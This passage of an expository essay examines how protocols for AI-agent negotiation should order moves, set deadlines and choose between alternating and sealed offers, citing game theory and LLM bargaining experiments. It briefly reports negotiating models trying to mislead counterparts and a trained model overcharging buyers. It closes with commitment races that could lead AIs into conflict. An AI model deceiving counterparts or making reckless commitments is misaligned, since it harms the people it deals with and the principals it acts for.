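If the running sale were split as GPT-5.1 agents split theirs with two messages and full information, the price would be 98.4 when the seller starts and 40.2 when the buyer starts. These prices are almost exactly what backward induction predicts for a single offer. People often refuse such offers, but these agents mostly accepted them. With six messages, the prices would be 84.7 and 59.6, less than half as far apart. Grok 4.7 agents still gave the starter nearly everything when one side started and more than four fifths when the other did.

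With full information, six other models also reached more even deals as the talks got longer. With two messages, completed deals had an average Nash score of 0.02 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.06 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.24 for Claude Opus 5.5. With six messages, both GPT-6 models averaged 0.83 and Claude averaged 0.92. A single deal with a score of 0.83 splits the surplus about 71 to 29, while one with a score of 0.02 gives one side less than 1%.

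The starter's gain in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment, which they describe as a first-mover advantage, could instead come from making the last offer. Under their protocol, an agent may propose a price only if the other still has a message left to answer it, so the final message can only accept or reject. Their limits of two, four and six messages therefore allow one, three and five offers, and the starter always makes both the first and the last. The experiment can't show which of the two produced the gain. A limit of three or five messages would separate them by giving the last offer to the other agent.

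The same rule makes the effect of longer talks more surprising. Since neither side loses anything by waiting, by backward induction the starter should get everything at all three limits when both sides know the cost and value. The more even deals therefore came from how the models bargain. One plausible reason is that a responder with more messages can make counteroffers, and many agents settle before the last offer. GPT-5.1 made its last possible offer in 17 of 30 six-message negotiations with full information, often demanding more than before, but in only 5 of 30 with coarse information.

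Other evidence hints that the last offer matters more than the first. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the agent that didn't open held the last offer, and opening raised the buyer's share by only 1.3 percentage points. GPT-5.1 sellers who started the six-message talks also held the last offer, and starting gained them 42 points. But the experiments also differ in the models, the cost of delay and what the agents knew, among other things, so they can't settle the matter.

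An agent's place in the move order can also determine whether information helps it. With two messages and the seller starting, sellers of all ten models gained more when they knew the buyer's exact value than when they knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer started, the seller could only say yes or no, so it had little use for the buyer's value. In that setup, when only the seller had the exact figures, sellers of nine models gained nothing from them or did worse.

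Extra turns help more when agents must discover what the other side wants. In a separate test, Erdogan and colleagues had agents exchange two kinds of goods and raised the message limit from two to twelve. GPT-5.1's total gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when each agent knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points when both knew everything. The test covered just six markets, but it suggests that a designer who gives agents more information can allow fewer turns.

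### What the extra rounds cost

The agents in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average. In the benchmark equilibrium, agents with the same information settle in 1.25 rounds. Liang and Xu's agents lost some surplus by waiting, and some by failing to agree or choosing poor terms. The table separates these losses, in percentage points of the available surplus.

| Discount factors (buyer, seller) | Average rounds | Lost to delay | Lost to failed or poor deals | Total shortfall |
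|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9 | 3.39 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 25.3 |
| 0.7, 0.9 | 3.09 | 32.3 | 3.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.4, 0.9 | 2.63 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 2.82 | 30.2 | 4.5 | 34.7 |
| All | 2.98 | 29.2 | 4.6 | 33.8 |

Delay alone reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34%, several times the loss from failures and poor terms combined. In equilibrium, delay would have reduced it by only 3.6%.

These losses depend on the discount factors in the prompts, and Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test. When software trades offers in seconds, a deal loses almost no value over three rounds. But if a deal loses 10% of its value per day and a manager takes a day to approve each offer, the 20.5 points in the first row are a fair estimate of the loss. A designer should therefore count the rounds that wait for a person separately from those that software completes alone.

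It is less clear whether the extra rounds led to better deals. The strongest models took 3.25 rounds and realised 98.9% of the surplus before accounting for delay, while the weakest took 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0%. Liang and Xu suggest that capable agents use the extra rounds to search for better terms. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the weakest group, realised 98.7% in only 2.45 rounds. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, its negotiations got shorter without a significant change in deal quality.

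Some of the waiting only moved money from one side to the other. GPT-5.2 took 2.46 rounds to sell to the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept 65% of the surplus. With the roles reversed, the talks lasted 2.03 rounds and GPT-5-mini kept 48% as the seller. A lower cap on rounds might prevent this kind of holding out, though it would also make the last offer more important. Liang and Xu recommend round caps and final-offer procedures for urgent contracts, but they kept the cap at ten rounds throughout their experiment, so they didn't test the effect of a lower one.

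### Why agreements come at the last minute

People who bargain under a deadline often settle just before it. An agent that can choose when to make its offer may gain by waiting until the other agent only has time to accept or reject it. This is hard to check because the parties could also have settled late because they needed all the time they had.

Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, separated the two explanations with a game in which adding a deadline changes which player wins in theory. A proposer offers part of 25 tokens to a responder. If the responder refuses, the proposer must either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game with both sides getting nothing. Without a deadline, the responder can keep refusing and in theory ends up with 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by raising its offer than by walking away. With a deadline,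 the proposer can wait until the last second, offer one token and leave no time for another refusal.

The researchers ran the game with 96 people, who played 25 times each with changing partners.

| Result | No deadline | Three minutes | One minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder's average tokens in a deal | 13.34 | 11.48 | 10.52 |
| Games that ended in a deal | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| Late agreements | – | 75.6% in the last 20 seconds | 87.5% in the last 10 seconds |

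The deadlines shifted tokens to the proposers, but by far less than theory predicts. They also made failure more common. The three-minute deadline lengthened the talks, since proposers made their final offers about a minute later on average than with no deadline. People without a deadline made 42% of their deals in the first 40 seconds, so few of them needed three minutes to agree. A designer who adds a time limit to speed up negotiations may slow them down instead.

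A tighter deadline can also change the kind of deal people reach. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* (2019) reports an experiment that gave bargainers a two-thirds to one-third split as a reference point. Under greater time pressure, opening proposals and average settlements hardly changed, but equal splits became rarer, and failures and last-moment deals became more common.

Theory predicts a still more extreme result for software agents if each has its own secret deadline. *Bargaining with Deadlines* (Sandholm and Vulkan, 1999) analyses agents that can make and accept offers at any time. In the only equilibrium outcome, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent that has run out of time concedes everything. Suppose the seller's agent must finish by three o'clock and the buyer's by five. If the seller proposes 70 at noon, the buyer can infer that the seller is in a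 hurry and do better by waiting. The seller therefore says nothing until three and then sells for 40. In most cases, the discount factors do not change this result.

Current language models don't seem to stall like this, at least when the deadline is set in rounds. Liang and Xu removed every mention of discounting from some of their prompts but kept the ten-round cap, so waiting until round ten didn't reduce the agents' payoffs. An agent that reasoned backward would have seen that the outcome depended on round ten. Yet the models settled after 4.02 rounds on average, compared with 3.39 when both agents had a stated discount factor of 0.9. In the main experiment, only 24 of 2,160 negotiations reached the cap without a deal. Relying on this would be risky, because the tested models are no longer the strongest and a firm can easily tell its agent to hold out until the end.

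### Deadlines for a single offer

A protocol can also limit how long each offer stays open. On eBay, offers from buyers and sellers are valid for 48 hours, and people take about six hours on average to make a counteroffer. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) used millions of these negotiations to estimate the effects of a slow reply. Slow bargainers may differ from fast ones in other ways, so the researchers used each person's delays in earlier, unrelated negotiations to isolate the effect of delay.

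When sellers took twice as long to reply, buyers were 6.3% less likely to make another counteroffer, and the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%. The final price rose by only 74 cents. When buyers took twice as long, sellers became 5% more likely to accept. These results fit the idea that a slow reply signals strength, because someone who stands to gain a lot from a deal has more reason to hurry. Fong and Waisman can't tell whether people delayed on purpose.

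An agent could send the same signal by accident through its response time. If software answers routine offers in two seconds but passes serious ones to a manager, the other side can learn from the pause that an offer is close to acceptable. A platform could prevent this by collecting replies and releasing them at fixed intervals, but every round would then take as long as the slowest reply it allows for.

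Offers can also expire too soon. *Ultimatum Deadlines* uses a mathematical model and an experiment to study how long a proposer should leave an offer open, and reports that proposers tended to set deadlines that were too short. Proposers who were uncertain about the responder's situation did better with a longer deadline than they would have needed if they had been certain, unless the uncertainty was very large. An agent that gives its counterpart 30 seconds may therefore lose a good deal because the counterpart needs more time to check its stock or ask its principal.

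### Choosing how the talks end

A designer can fix the limit in advance, hide it, end the talks at random, or charge for each round. The table compares the theoretical predictions for each rule and for the case where the agents have secret deadlines of their own.

| Rule | Effect on stalling | Is there a final ultimatum? | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit known to both | Rewards the last proposer for waiting | Yes | The last proposer |
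| Separate secret deadlines | Both agents wait | No, the agent out of time gives in | The agent with the later deadline |
| One random limit hidden from both | Waiting may lose the deal | Only in the latest possible round | The agent more likely to have the last offer |
| Random termination after each refusal | Waiting may lose the deal | No | The opener, slightly |
| Percentage cost per round | Waiting shrinks both gains | No, unless there is also a limit | The agent that loses less by waiting |
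| Flat fee per round | Waiting costs both a fixed amount | No, unless there is also a limit | The agent with the lower fee |

A fixed limit is the easiest to build and explain. Its main defect is that it gives an advantage to the agent known in advance to make the last offer. The platform can remove this advantage by tossing a coin at the start of the final round to decide who makes that offer. In the running example of a sale, each side's expected gain from waiting for the final round is then 30, so neither has reason to accept less earlier, and the predicted price is 70.

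A limit on the number of offers is safer than a time limit. Under a time limit, the faster agent can submit its offer so late that the other only has time to accept, so a better connection gives an agent more bargaining power. If the talks must end at a certain hour, the platform can guarantee a minimum time to answer any offer that arrives just before then. A common closing time also helps when the principals have secret deadlines. If the platform closes the talks before either principal's deadline, neither agent gains by holding out until the other side's deadline.

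Per-round costs encourage agents to settle sooner, but in Liang and Xu's data the shorter talks didn't make up for the higher cost of each round. Lowering the buyer's stated factor from 0.9 to 0.4 shortened the talks by about three quarters of a round but increased the loss from delay from 20.5 to 33.8 points. Rubinstein showed in 1982 that when two agents pay different flat fees per round and have no deadline, the one with the lower fee gets nearly all the surplus. If the seller opens and pays 1 per round while the buyer pays 2, the predicted price is 100. With the fees swapped, it is 41. Real agents probably won't follow this prediction exactly, but it is a reason not to charge agents different amounts per message.

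A platform can produce an even split by hiding the round limit, if it chooses the limit well. Suppose the seller makes the first offer, neither side loses anything by waiting, and the platform secretly tosses a coin to decide whether the talks last five rounds or six.

1. In round six, the buyer would have the last offer and could buy at 40, gaining 60.
2. In round five, a buyer that refuses reaches round six only half the time. Refusing is therefore worth 30 to it, and the seller can ask 70.
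3. In round four, the seller can expect 30 by waiting, so the buyer offers 70. The same reasoning leads to 70 in every earlier round.

The price would have been 100 if the agents had known that the limit was five, and 40 if they had known that it was six. When agents lose nothing by delay and care only about their average gain, each one's share equals its chance of making the last offer. The platform must draw a new limit for every negotiation, because a firm that bargains there a thousand times will soon discover a fixed one. Agents that reach round six will know that it is the last, so the one making the offer can still give an ultimatum.

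Random termination avoids that problem. After each refusal, the platform ends the talks with a fixed probability, say 10%, so no agent knows that its offer is the last. A gain in the next round is worth 10% less because the talks may end first, and this risk affects bargaining in the same way as a discount factor of 0.9. The predicted prices are therefore 71.6 when the seller opens and 68.4 when the buyer does, even if the agents lose nothing by waiting.

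Random termination will sometimes stop two agents that were about to agree. If the platform has a 10% chance of ending the talks after each round, a deal that takes three rounds will be completed 81% of the time. At 2%, it will be completed 96% of the time, but the agents have less reason to hurry, and talks that can't succeed last 50 rounds on average. Liang and Xu mention forced termination as something to test in future work, and it is not yet known whether language models respond to the risk as theory predicts.

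Most platforms would want a hard cap on rounds as well as the random rule, and they should set it high. With a 10% chance of termination each round, a cap of ten rounds lowers the predicted price when the seller opens from 71.6 to 60.6, because the buyer would make the tenth and last offer. With a cap of 40, the price stays within half a unit of 71.6, and fewer than 2% of talks without a deal would last that long.

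## Choosing between alternating and simultaneous offers

Under alternating offers, one agent goes first and, if the number of turns is limited, one agent makes the last offer. Simultaneous offers remove both positions because each agent sets its price for a round before seeing the other's. But for the same reason, two agents that both want a deal can name prices that don't meet.

### The Nash demand game

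John Nash described the simplest version, now called the *Nash demand game*, in 1953. Two agents each claim part of a surplus without seeing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the surplus, each agent gets what it claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. In the running sale, the seller's claim amounts to an asking price and the buyer's to a bid.

With simultaneous offers, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. If the buyer will bid 70, the seller does best to ask exactly 70, and the same holds at 41, at 99 and at every price between. Failing to trade can also be an equilibrium, because if the seller asks 100 and the buyer bids 40, neither can gain by changing its own price alone. Backward induction picks out one price under alternating offers with known values, but it can't do so when both agents move once and at the same time.

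Agents that can't tell which equilibrium they are in will sometimes miss a deal. Suppose a sale takes place at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least as high as the ask. The seller asks either 60 (soft) or 80 (tough), and the buyer bids either 80 (soft) or 60 (tough). In one equilibrium, each agent is soft two thirds of the time and tough one third of the time. The average price is a fair 70, but one negotiation in nine fails because both agents are tough, even though both know a deal is possible.

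### Sealed offers when values are private

Real agents seldom know each other's limits. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses sealed offers for that case. The buyer submits a bid and the seller an ask, and in the version most often studied, they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Each agent has a reason to shade its offer. A buyer that bids less, for example, pays less when it trades but trades less often.

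To see how much an agent should shade its offer, suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, finds an equilibrium in which each side's offer rises in a straight line with its value or cost.

1. Suppose the seller asks s plus a fixed multiple of its cost. A buyer that raises its bid b slightly wins a few more sales, each worth v − b to it, but pays half the increase on every sale it would have made anyway.
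2. These effects balance at a bid of 2v/3 + s/3.
3. If the buyer bids t + 2v/3, the same reasoning gives the seller an ask of 2c/3 + (t + 2/3)/3.
4. The constants must agree, so t = s/3 and s = (t + 2/3)/3. The solution is s = 1/4 and t = 1/12.

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A deal would benefit both sides half the time, but they trade only 28% of the time, as Crawford (2015) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*. The missed deals are the ones with little to gain, so the agents still realise 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gains.

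The table moves the same equilibrium to a range of 20 to 100, where the minimum gap becomes 20.

| Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Ask | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 53.3 | 80 | Sale at 66.7 |
| 40 | 60 | 53.3 | 53.3 | Sale at 53.3 |
| 60 | 75 | 66.7 | 63.3 | No deal, and a surplus of 15 lost |

There are still many equilibria when values are private. The MIT notes give another family, in which all trade happens at one price, say 60. Buyers that value the good at 60 or more bid 60, sellers with costs of 60 or less ask 60, and everyone else stays out. This realises 75% of the possible gains, somewhat less than the linear equilibrium. A seller with a cost of 65 never trades, even with a buyer that values the good at 100.

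A platform could impose such a price itself and let each agent answer yes or no. This gives up some deals, but an agent then has no reason to shade or to guess about the other side. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value, a suitable fixed price loses at most half the possible gains.

### Why no turn order recovers the missing deals

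It is tempting to think that the buyer worth 75 and the seller with a cost of 60 would find each other if they could only talk for longer. Sometimes they would. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can make agents trade in every case where a deal would benefit both. Their result holds under these conditions:

- Each agent knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and the two are statistically independent.
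- Each reservation price can fall anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Each agent cares only about its average gain and can stay out if it expects to lose.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.
- The agents play an equilibrium.

The proof uses the *revelation principle* to cover every protocol, from one sealed offer each to a hundred rounds of alternating offers. For any equilibrium of any protocol, the talks can be replaced with a mediator that asks each agent in confidence for its reservation price, works out what each would have done in the original talks, and imposes the outcome. If an agent could gain by lying to the mediator, it could have gained in the original talks by acting as if it had a different reservation price, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Every protocol therefore has an equivalent in which honesty is an equilibrium, and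 the proof only needs to show that no protocol of this kind always makes the efficient trade.

An honest protocol of that kind is too expensive. One way to encourage honesty is to charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither agent's own report affects its price. If the cost is 40 and the value is 100, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 100, and a third party has to supply the other 60. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate the smallest subsidy needed for honest reporting. For values and costs spread evenly from 20 to 100, it averages 13.3 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from trade between such agents.

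They also show that, for this even spread, no protocol beats the linear equilibrium of sealed offers, so alternating offers can at best match its 84%. Crawford points out that this is a coincidence of the even spread, and that for most other distributions the sealed-offer rule falls short of the best possible protocol.

*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* models turn-taking between a buyer and a seller who both have private information. They lose by waiting and must weigh what each offer reveals, and their bargaining is inefficient too. But taking turns may make the outcome easier to predict. Kalyan Chatterjee and Larry Samuelson (1987), in *Bargaining with Two-sided Incomplete Information*, found that their model of alternating offers without a deadline almost always has a single equilibrium, whereas the sealed-offer game has many.

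A marketplace operator that keeps the difference between what buyers pay and sellers receive makes the most money by allowing even fewer trades. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's analysis, the most profitable rules for such an operator allow a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 40 on the 20-to-100 scale. If the cost is 40 and the value is 100, the buyer pays 80, the seller gets 60 and the operator keeps 20. These rules realise only half the possible gains from trade, so a firm joining an agent marketplace has reason to ask how the operator makes its money.

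The conditions also show when a designer can avoid the result. If costs are always below 50 and values always above it, every sale goes through at a fixed price of 50. A fixed price can also work when only a few costs and values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces a sale exactly when there is something to gain. Subsidies also work, as does having one firm own both agents, because it can program both to report honestly.

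### Agents that don't play the equilibrium

Language models may not shade their offers as the theory predicts. Crawford works out what happens when traders reason only a step or two ahead, as most people seem to in experiments. The simplest such trader assumes that the other side is equally likely to offer any price in the range. This is too optimistic, so the trader shades too much. A trader that thinks one step further expects to face this first type and shades less. The table shows what two traders of the same type achieve with sealed offers on the 20-to-100 scale.

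| What each agent expects of the other | Smallest surplus that leads to a deal | Gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| Any price is equally likely | 40 | 50% |
| The equilibrium offers | 20 | 84% |
| An opponent that thinks any price is equally likely | 13.3 | Over 90% |

The same rule can therefore waste half the gains or less than a tenth of them, depending on what each agent assumes about the other. Sealed offers are probably more sensitive to these assumptions than alternating offers, because an agent that guesses wrong can't make another offer.

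Some evidence suggests that language models close more deals than the theory allows. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a model long since superseded, bargained by alternating offers without knowing each other's limits. They traded in about 92% of cases, while the maximum in related theoretical models is about 74%. The comparison is loose because the agents were not told what range of values to expect, and no theory fits that case exactly. The prompts told the agents to be aggressive and rational, but a model that only partly follows such instructions will accept deals when a calculating trader would hold out for better terms.

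Deng and colleagues also found that the seller, which always opened, gained a strong advantage when both agents had complete information, but not when values were private. If this carries over to current models, simultaneous offers remove only a small advantage in the setting that suits them best, where values are private.

### Simultaneous offers in rounds

A single round is harsh, but a designer can let agents try again. Under the monotonic concession protocol, whenever the simultaneous proposals don't overlap, each agent may concede or keep its proposal. The talks fail if neither concedes.

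Zeuthen proposed that the agent with more to lose if the talks fail should give way. Each agent's *risk ratio* is what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal, divided by what it would lose if the talks failed. Suppose the seller in the running example asks 90 and the buyer bids 55.

1. The seller would gain 50 at its own price and 15 at the buyer's, so its ratio is 35/50, or 0.70.
2. The buyer would gain 45 at its own price and 10 at the seller's, so its ratio is 35/45, or 0.78.
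3. The seller has the lower ratio and concedes, by just enough to put its ratio above the buyer's. Any ask below 85 does this, so with whole-number prices it asks 84.
4. The ratios are now 0.66 for the seller and 0.64 for the buyer, and it is the buyer's turn to move. It raises its bid to 57.

When the agents negotiate only over price, the one claiming more for itself always concedes. Their claims shrink in turn until they meet at about 70, after 16 concessions. This price maximises the product of their gains. The rule leads to it whatever the opening offers, so an extreme opening offer does not help.

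The procedure's weakness is that each agent needs the other's reservation price to compute the ratios in steps 1 and 2. If the buyer can convince the seller that its value is 80, the procedure ends near 60 and the buyer gains 40 instead of 30. The flaw at the last step also remains, because at equal ratios each agent would rather the other concede. The Zeuthen rule is useful when a platform can verify the values and run the calculation itself, but the platform could then just announce 70 and save the agents 16 rounds.

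### What language models do with simultaneous offers

Erdogan and colleagues tested current models in single-round double auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price for one unit. The rule ranked the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then paired them in that order. Each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. The researchers ran 30 such markets per model and varied what the agents knew. In one condition, every agent saw how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, every agent also saw the exact figures. The table gives the share of the possible gains that five of the ten models realised.

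| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash, nine of the ten, did worse when traders knew each other's exact values and costs. Traders still found the right partners, and each model would have realised more than 99% of the gains if every profitable pair had traded. Pairs failed to agree on a price because sellers of every model asked for more above their costs once they knew the buyers' values, and buyers of nearly every model bid further below their own values. For example, if a buyer who values an item at 90 and a seller whose cost is 30 both know these figures, the buyer may bid 50 and the seller may ask 70, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of 60. Losses were largest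 where even the least profitable pair had a lot to gain.

This is the Nash demand game again. Full information seems to have replaced cautious guessing with incompatible demands, although in theory it should help by removing the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. Mixing models did not help either. All six pairings of four different models lost between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points when they saw the exact figures. However, every model ran at low reasoning effort, and models that thought for longer might coordinate better.

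The same models reacted differently when they took turns. In Erdogan and colleagues' alternating negotiations with four messages, GPT-5.1 reached agreement in 70% of cases when the agents knew only that a deal was possible, and in 93.3% when they knew the exact figures. For Grok 4.7 with six messages, the rate rose from 80% to 100%. The deals were often very lopsided. An agent that can only accept or refuse a greedy offer usually accepts it, whereas two greedy sealed offers prevent a sale. I would not rely too heavily on this contrast.

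 The auctions had six traders, a single round and different values, so the order of moves was only one of several differences.

Allowing more rounds seems to solve much of the problem. In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) gave a buyer and a seller up to six rounds of simultaneous offers, each with a message attached. The agents traded at the midpoint as soon as the bid reached the ask. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each bargained with a copy of itself 320 times over cheap goods such as rice and soap. They reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every information condition. When both agents knew both reservation prices, the buyer's average share was between 50% and 56%, a far more even split than in many of the short alternating talks.

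With simultaneous offers, one agent still moved the other's price towards its own. When only one agent knew both reservation prices, it should in theory have done better, but it did worse with all five models. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70% of the surplus and uninformed sellers 62% to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agent conceded towards the uninformed agent's extreme price. Hiding offers within a round protects only the first offer from this influence, because after that each agent has seen the other's earlier offers.

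The informed agents also tried to mislead, but gained nothing from it. A separate model rated their honesty at a little over 1 on a scale where 0 means outright lies and 2 means withholding information without lying. Training had more worrying effects. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gains as a seller, one version pushed the average price above what the good was worth to the buyer. When they trained one model to play both sides, it closed fewer deals than before, and total gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus in some conditions.

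The high deal rates need a large caveat because the researchers drew costs from the lower half of each price range and values from the upper half, so a deal was always possible. For rice, costs ran from $1.20 to $2.10 and values from $2.10 to $3.00, so every sale could have been made at a fixed price of $2.10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result does not apply to such cases. The researchers did not test the hard cases, such as a cost of 60 and a value of 75 drawn from the same range.

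Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tried alternating offers in preliminary experiments and found them "qualitatively similar and more expensive". They give no figures, so the comparison is very weak evidence. Almost every negotiation in their main experiment ended in a deal, which leaves little room for either protocol to do better than the other. Small tests also miss differences that would matter to a business. To reliably detect a fall in the agreement rate from 95% to 90%, a tester needs more than 400 negotiations under each protocol.

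No published experiment seems to compare alternating and simultaneous offers directly, using the same models, values and information for both. Such a test would be inexpensive to run. It should include pairs of agents with little or nothing to gain from a deal, and it should match the number of offers each agent can make, since a simultaneous round contains two offers and an alternating turn contains only one.

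### Which form suits which negotiation

Simultaneous offers fit best when the agents are settling a single price, neither knows the other's limit, and neither has a good claim to open or close the talks. They also suit markets where several rivals bid at once, because bidding faster then gives no advantage. Evidence from both experiments suggests allowing several rounds and not showing the agents each other's exact values. If the agents know which round is the last, that round is a one-shot demand game, so a hidden or random limit on the number of rounds is useful here, as it is in alternating talks.

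Alternating offers are the better choice when a deal has several terms. If the seller submits early delivery at 80 and the buyer simultaneously submits late delivery at 62, averaging the prices wouldn't settle the delivery date. The platform can instead ask both sides for a sealed price on each version. If the seller asks 75 for early delivery and 66 for late, and the buyer bids 82 and 68, both versions are possible, and the platform picks early delivery because the bid exceeds the ask by 7 rather than 2. But ten terms with two options each would require 1,024 prices from each side, and agents that take turns can find a good package without listing them all.

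Alternating offers are also safer when both sides know what the deal is worth to each of them and failing to agree would be worse than an uneven deal. A hospital's agent buying a scarce drug, for example, would rather overpay than lose the order because the two sides' sealed offers were incompatible. The designer then has to address the advantage of making the last offer, for instance by choosing the final proposer at random.

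A platform can also combine the two. Both agents submit a sealed opening price, and the platform reveals the prices together. If the prices overlap, the agents trade at the midpoint. If not, they take turns making offers, starting from those prices. Neither agent sees the other's opening price before choosing its own, and two aggressive openings can still lead to a deal. But agents that expect a second stage will probably open more aggressively, so fewer sealed prices will overlap than in a single-round auction.

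## Ordering moves when agents can cooperate or defect

Once two agents have agreed on a price of 70, the seller still has to ship and the buyer still has to pay. Agents also negotiate joint actions in which neither pays the other, such as sharing data or placing a bulk order together. In each case an agent can *cooperate* by doing its part or *defect* by not doing it. Whether it helps to have one agent move first, with the other watching, depends on what each stands to gain by defecting.

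### How the effect of order depends on the game

Suppose nobody enforces the deal in the running sale. The table gives the seller's gain, then the buyer's.

| | Buyer pays | Buyer doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | 30, 30 | −40, 100 |
| Seller doesn't ship | 70, −70 | 0, 0 |

The seller is 40 better off keeping the good, and the buyer is 70 better off keeping the money, whatever the other does. If both do so, they lose the whole surplus of 60. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

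A single sale between agents that care only about their own gain fails even if they take turns. If the seller ships first, the buyer gains 100 by not paying and 30 by paying, so it doesn't pay. The seller foresees this and doesn't ship. A buyer won't pay first for the same reason.

Order matters if some agents that move second cooperate when the first mover has cooperated. If a seller ships first and the probability of payment is q, its average gain is 30q − 40(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 57%. A buyer that pays first risks losing 70 and needs to be more than 70% sure that the seller will ship. If both move simultaneously, the seller gains more by not shipping, even when it is certain that the buyer will pay.

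Language models do show this kind of trust. In a trust game, a sender can pass points to a receiver, who decides how many to return. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so in theory a sender who expects this sends nothing. But *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that three models, all long superseded, sent about half their points in a single game, much as people did.

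The agent with more reason to keep its word should move last. Suppose the seller would lose 50 in reputation by cheating and the buyer would lose nothing. If the buyer pays first, the seller nets 30 by shipping and only 20 by keeping the good, so the sale goes through. If the seller ships first, the sale fails because the buyer has no reason to pay once it has the good.

In a *stag hunt*, an agent does best by cooperating if its partner cooperates, but cooperating alone leaves it worse off than defecting. Suppose two buyers can join a bulk order or buy separately. The supplier gives a discount only if both join, and a buyer that joins alone is left with stock it can't use.

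| | Second buyer joins | Second buyer buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| First buyer joins | 30, 30 | −20, 10 |
| First buyer buys alone | 10, −20 | 10, 10 |

There are two equilibria, one where both buyers join and one where both buy alone. With simultaneous moves, a buyer should join only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will. If one buyer joins first and the other sees it, the second gains 30 by joining and only 10 by buying alone, so it joins too. By backward induction, both buyers join, whichever moves first. This works only if the first move is binding, because the second buyer can't rely on a leader that can quietly withdraw.

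*Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives a similar example from finance. Two traders can each close a position voluntarily at a cost of 1, or risk a forced closure that costs each of them 5. If they choose simultaneously, both may keep their positions, because a trader that closed alone would lose 6. If one chooses first, both close and lose 1 each. Current models may not often need sequential moves to cooperate, since those in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) mostly cooperated in a simultaneous stag hunt.

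The sealed offers in the running sale example, where each agent was either soft or tough, are a game of *chicken*. The name comes from drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves.

| | Soft buyer | Tough buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Soft seller | 30, 30 | 20, 40 |
| Tough seller | 40, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each agent does best by being tough with a soft opponent and soft with a tough one. In the simultaneous equilibrium described earlier, they miss one deal in nine and gain 26.7 each on average. If the seller moves first, it is tough and the buyer is soft. No deal fails, but the seller gains twice as much as the buyer. If a coin toss decides who moves first, each gains 30 on average.

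Most models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* gave way about 90% of the time in a simultaneous game of chicken, which avoids most collisions. Agreeing on who should give way is harder. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) asked copies of a small Google model to reach an outcome where exactly one gave way. Several rounds of sensible messages weren't enough. The copies succeeded reliably only after further training, with another trained model adjusting the rules.

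### The race to commit

If the first agent to commit wins at chicken, each agent has a reason to commit before the other. A seller's agent might publish code that cannot accept less than 80 before it has met a buyer. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that races to commit first could lead advanced AI systems to make disastrous commitments.

1. An agent that looks only at the consequences of its choices gives way to a commitment it has learned of, because resisting would cost it more.
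2. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the other has made up its mind.
3. Thinking and learning take time, so agents commit earlier and on less information than they otherwise would.
4. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in demands that clash.

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. In the running sale example, each would insist on 36 out of 60 and both would get nothing. Well-intentioned AIs can also end up in conflict. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they go to war because they define a fair demand differently.

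Kokotajlo argues that even a capable agent that sees the danger may not wait, because waiting gives up the advantage. The pressure to commit therefore comes before the agent has thought the matter through. People seldom end up in such standoffs, but they can't bind themselves by rewriting their own code, as an AI agent might.

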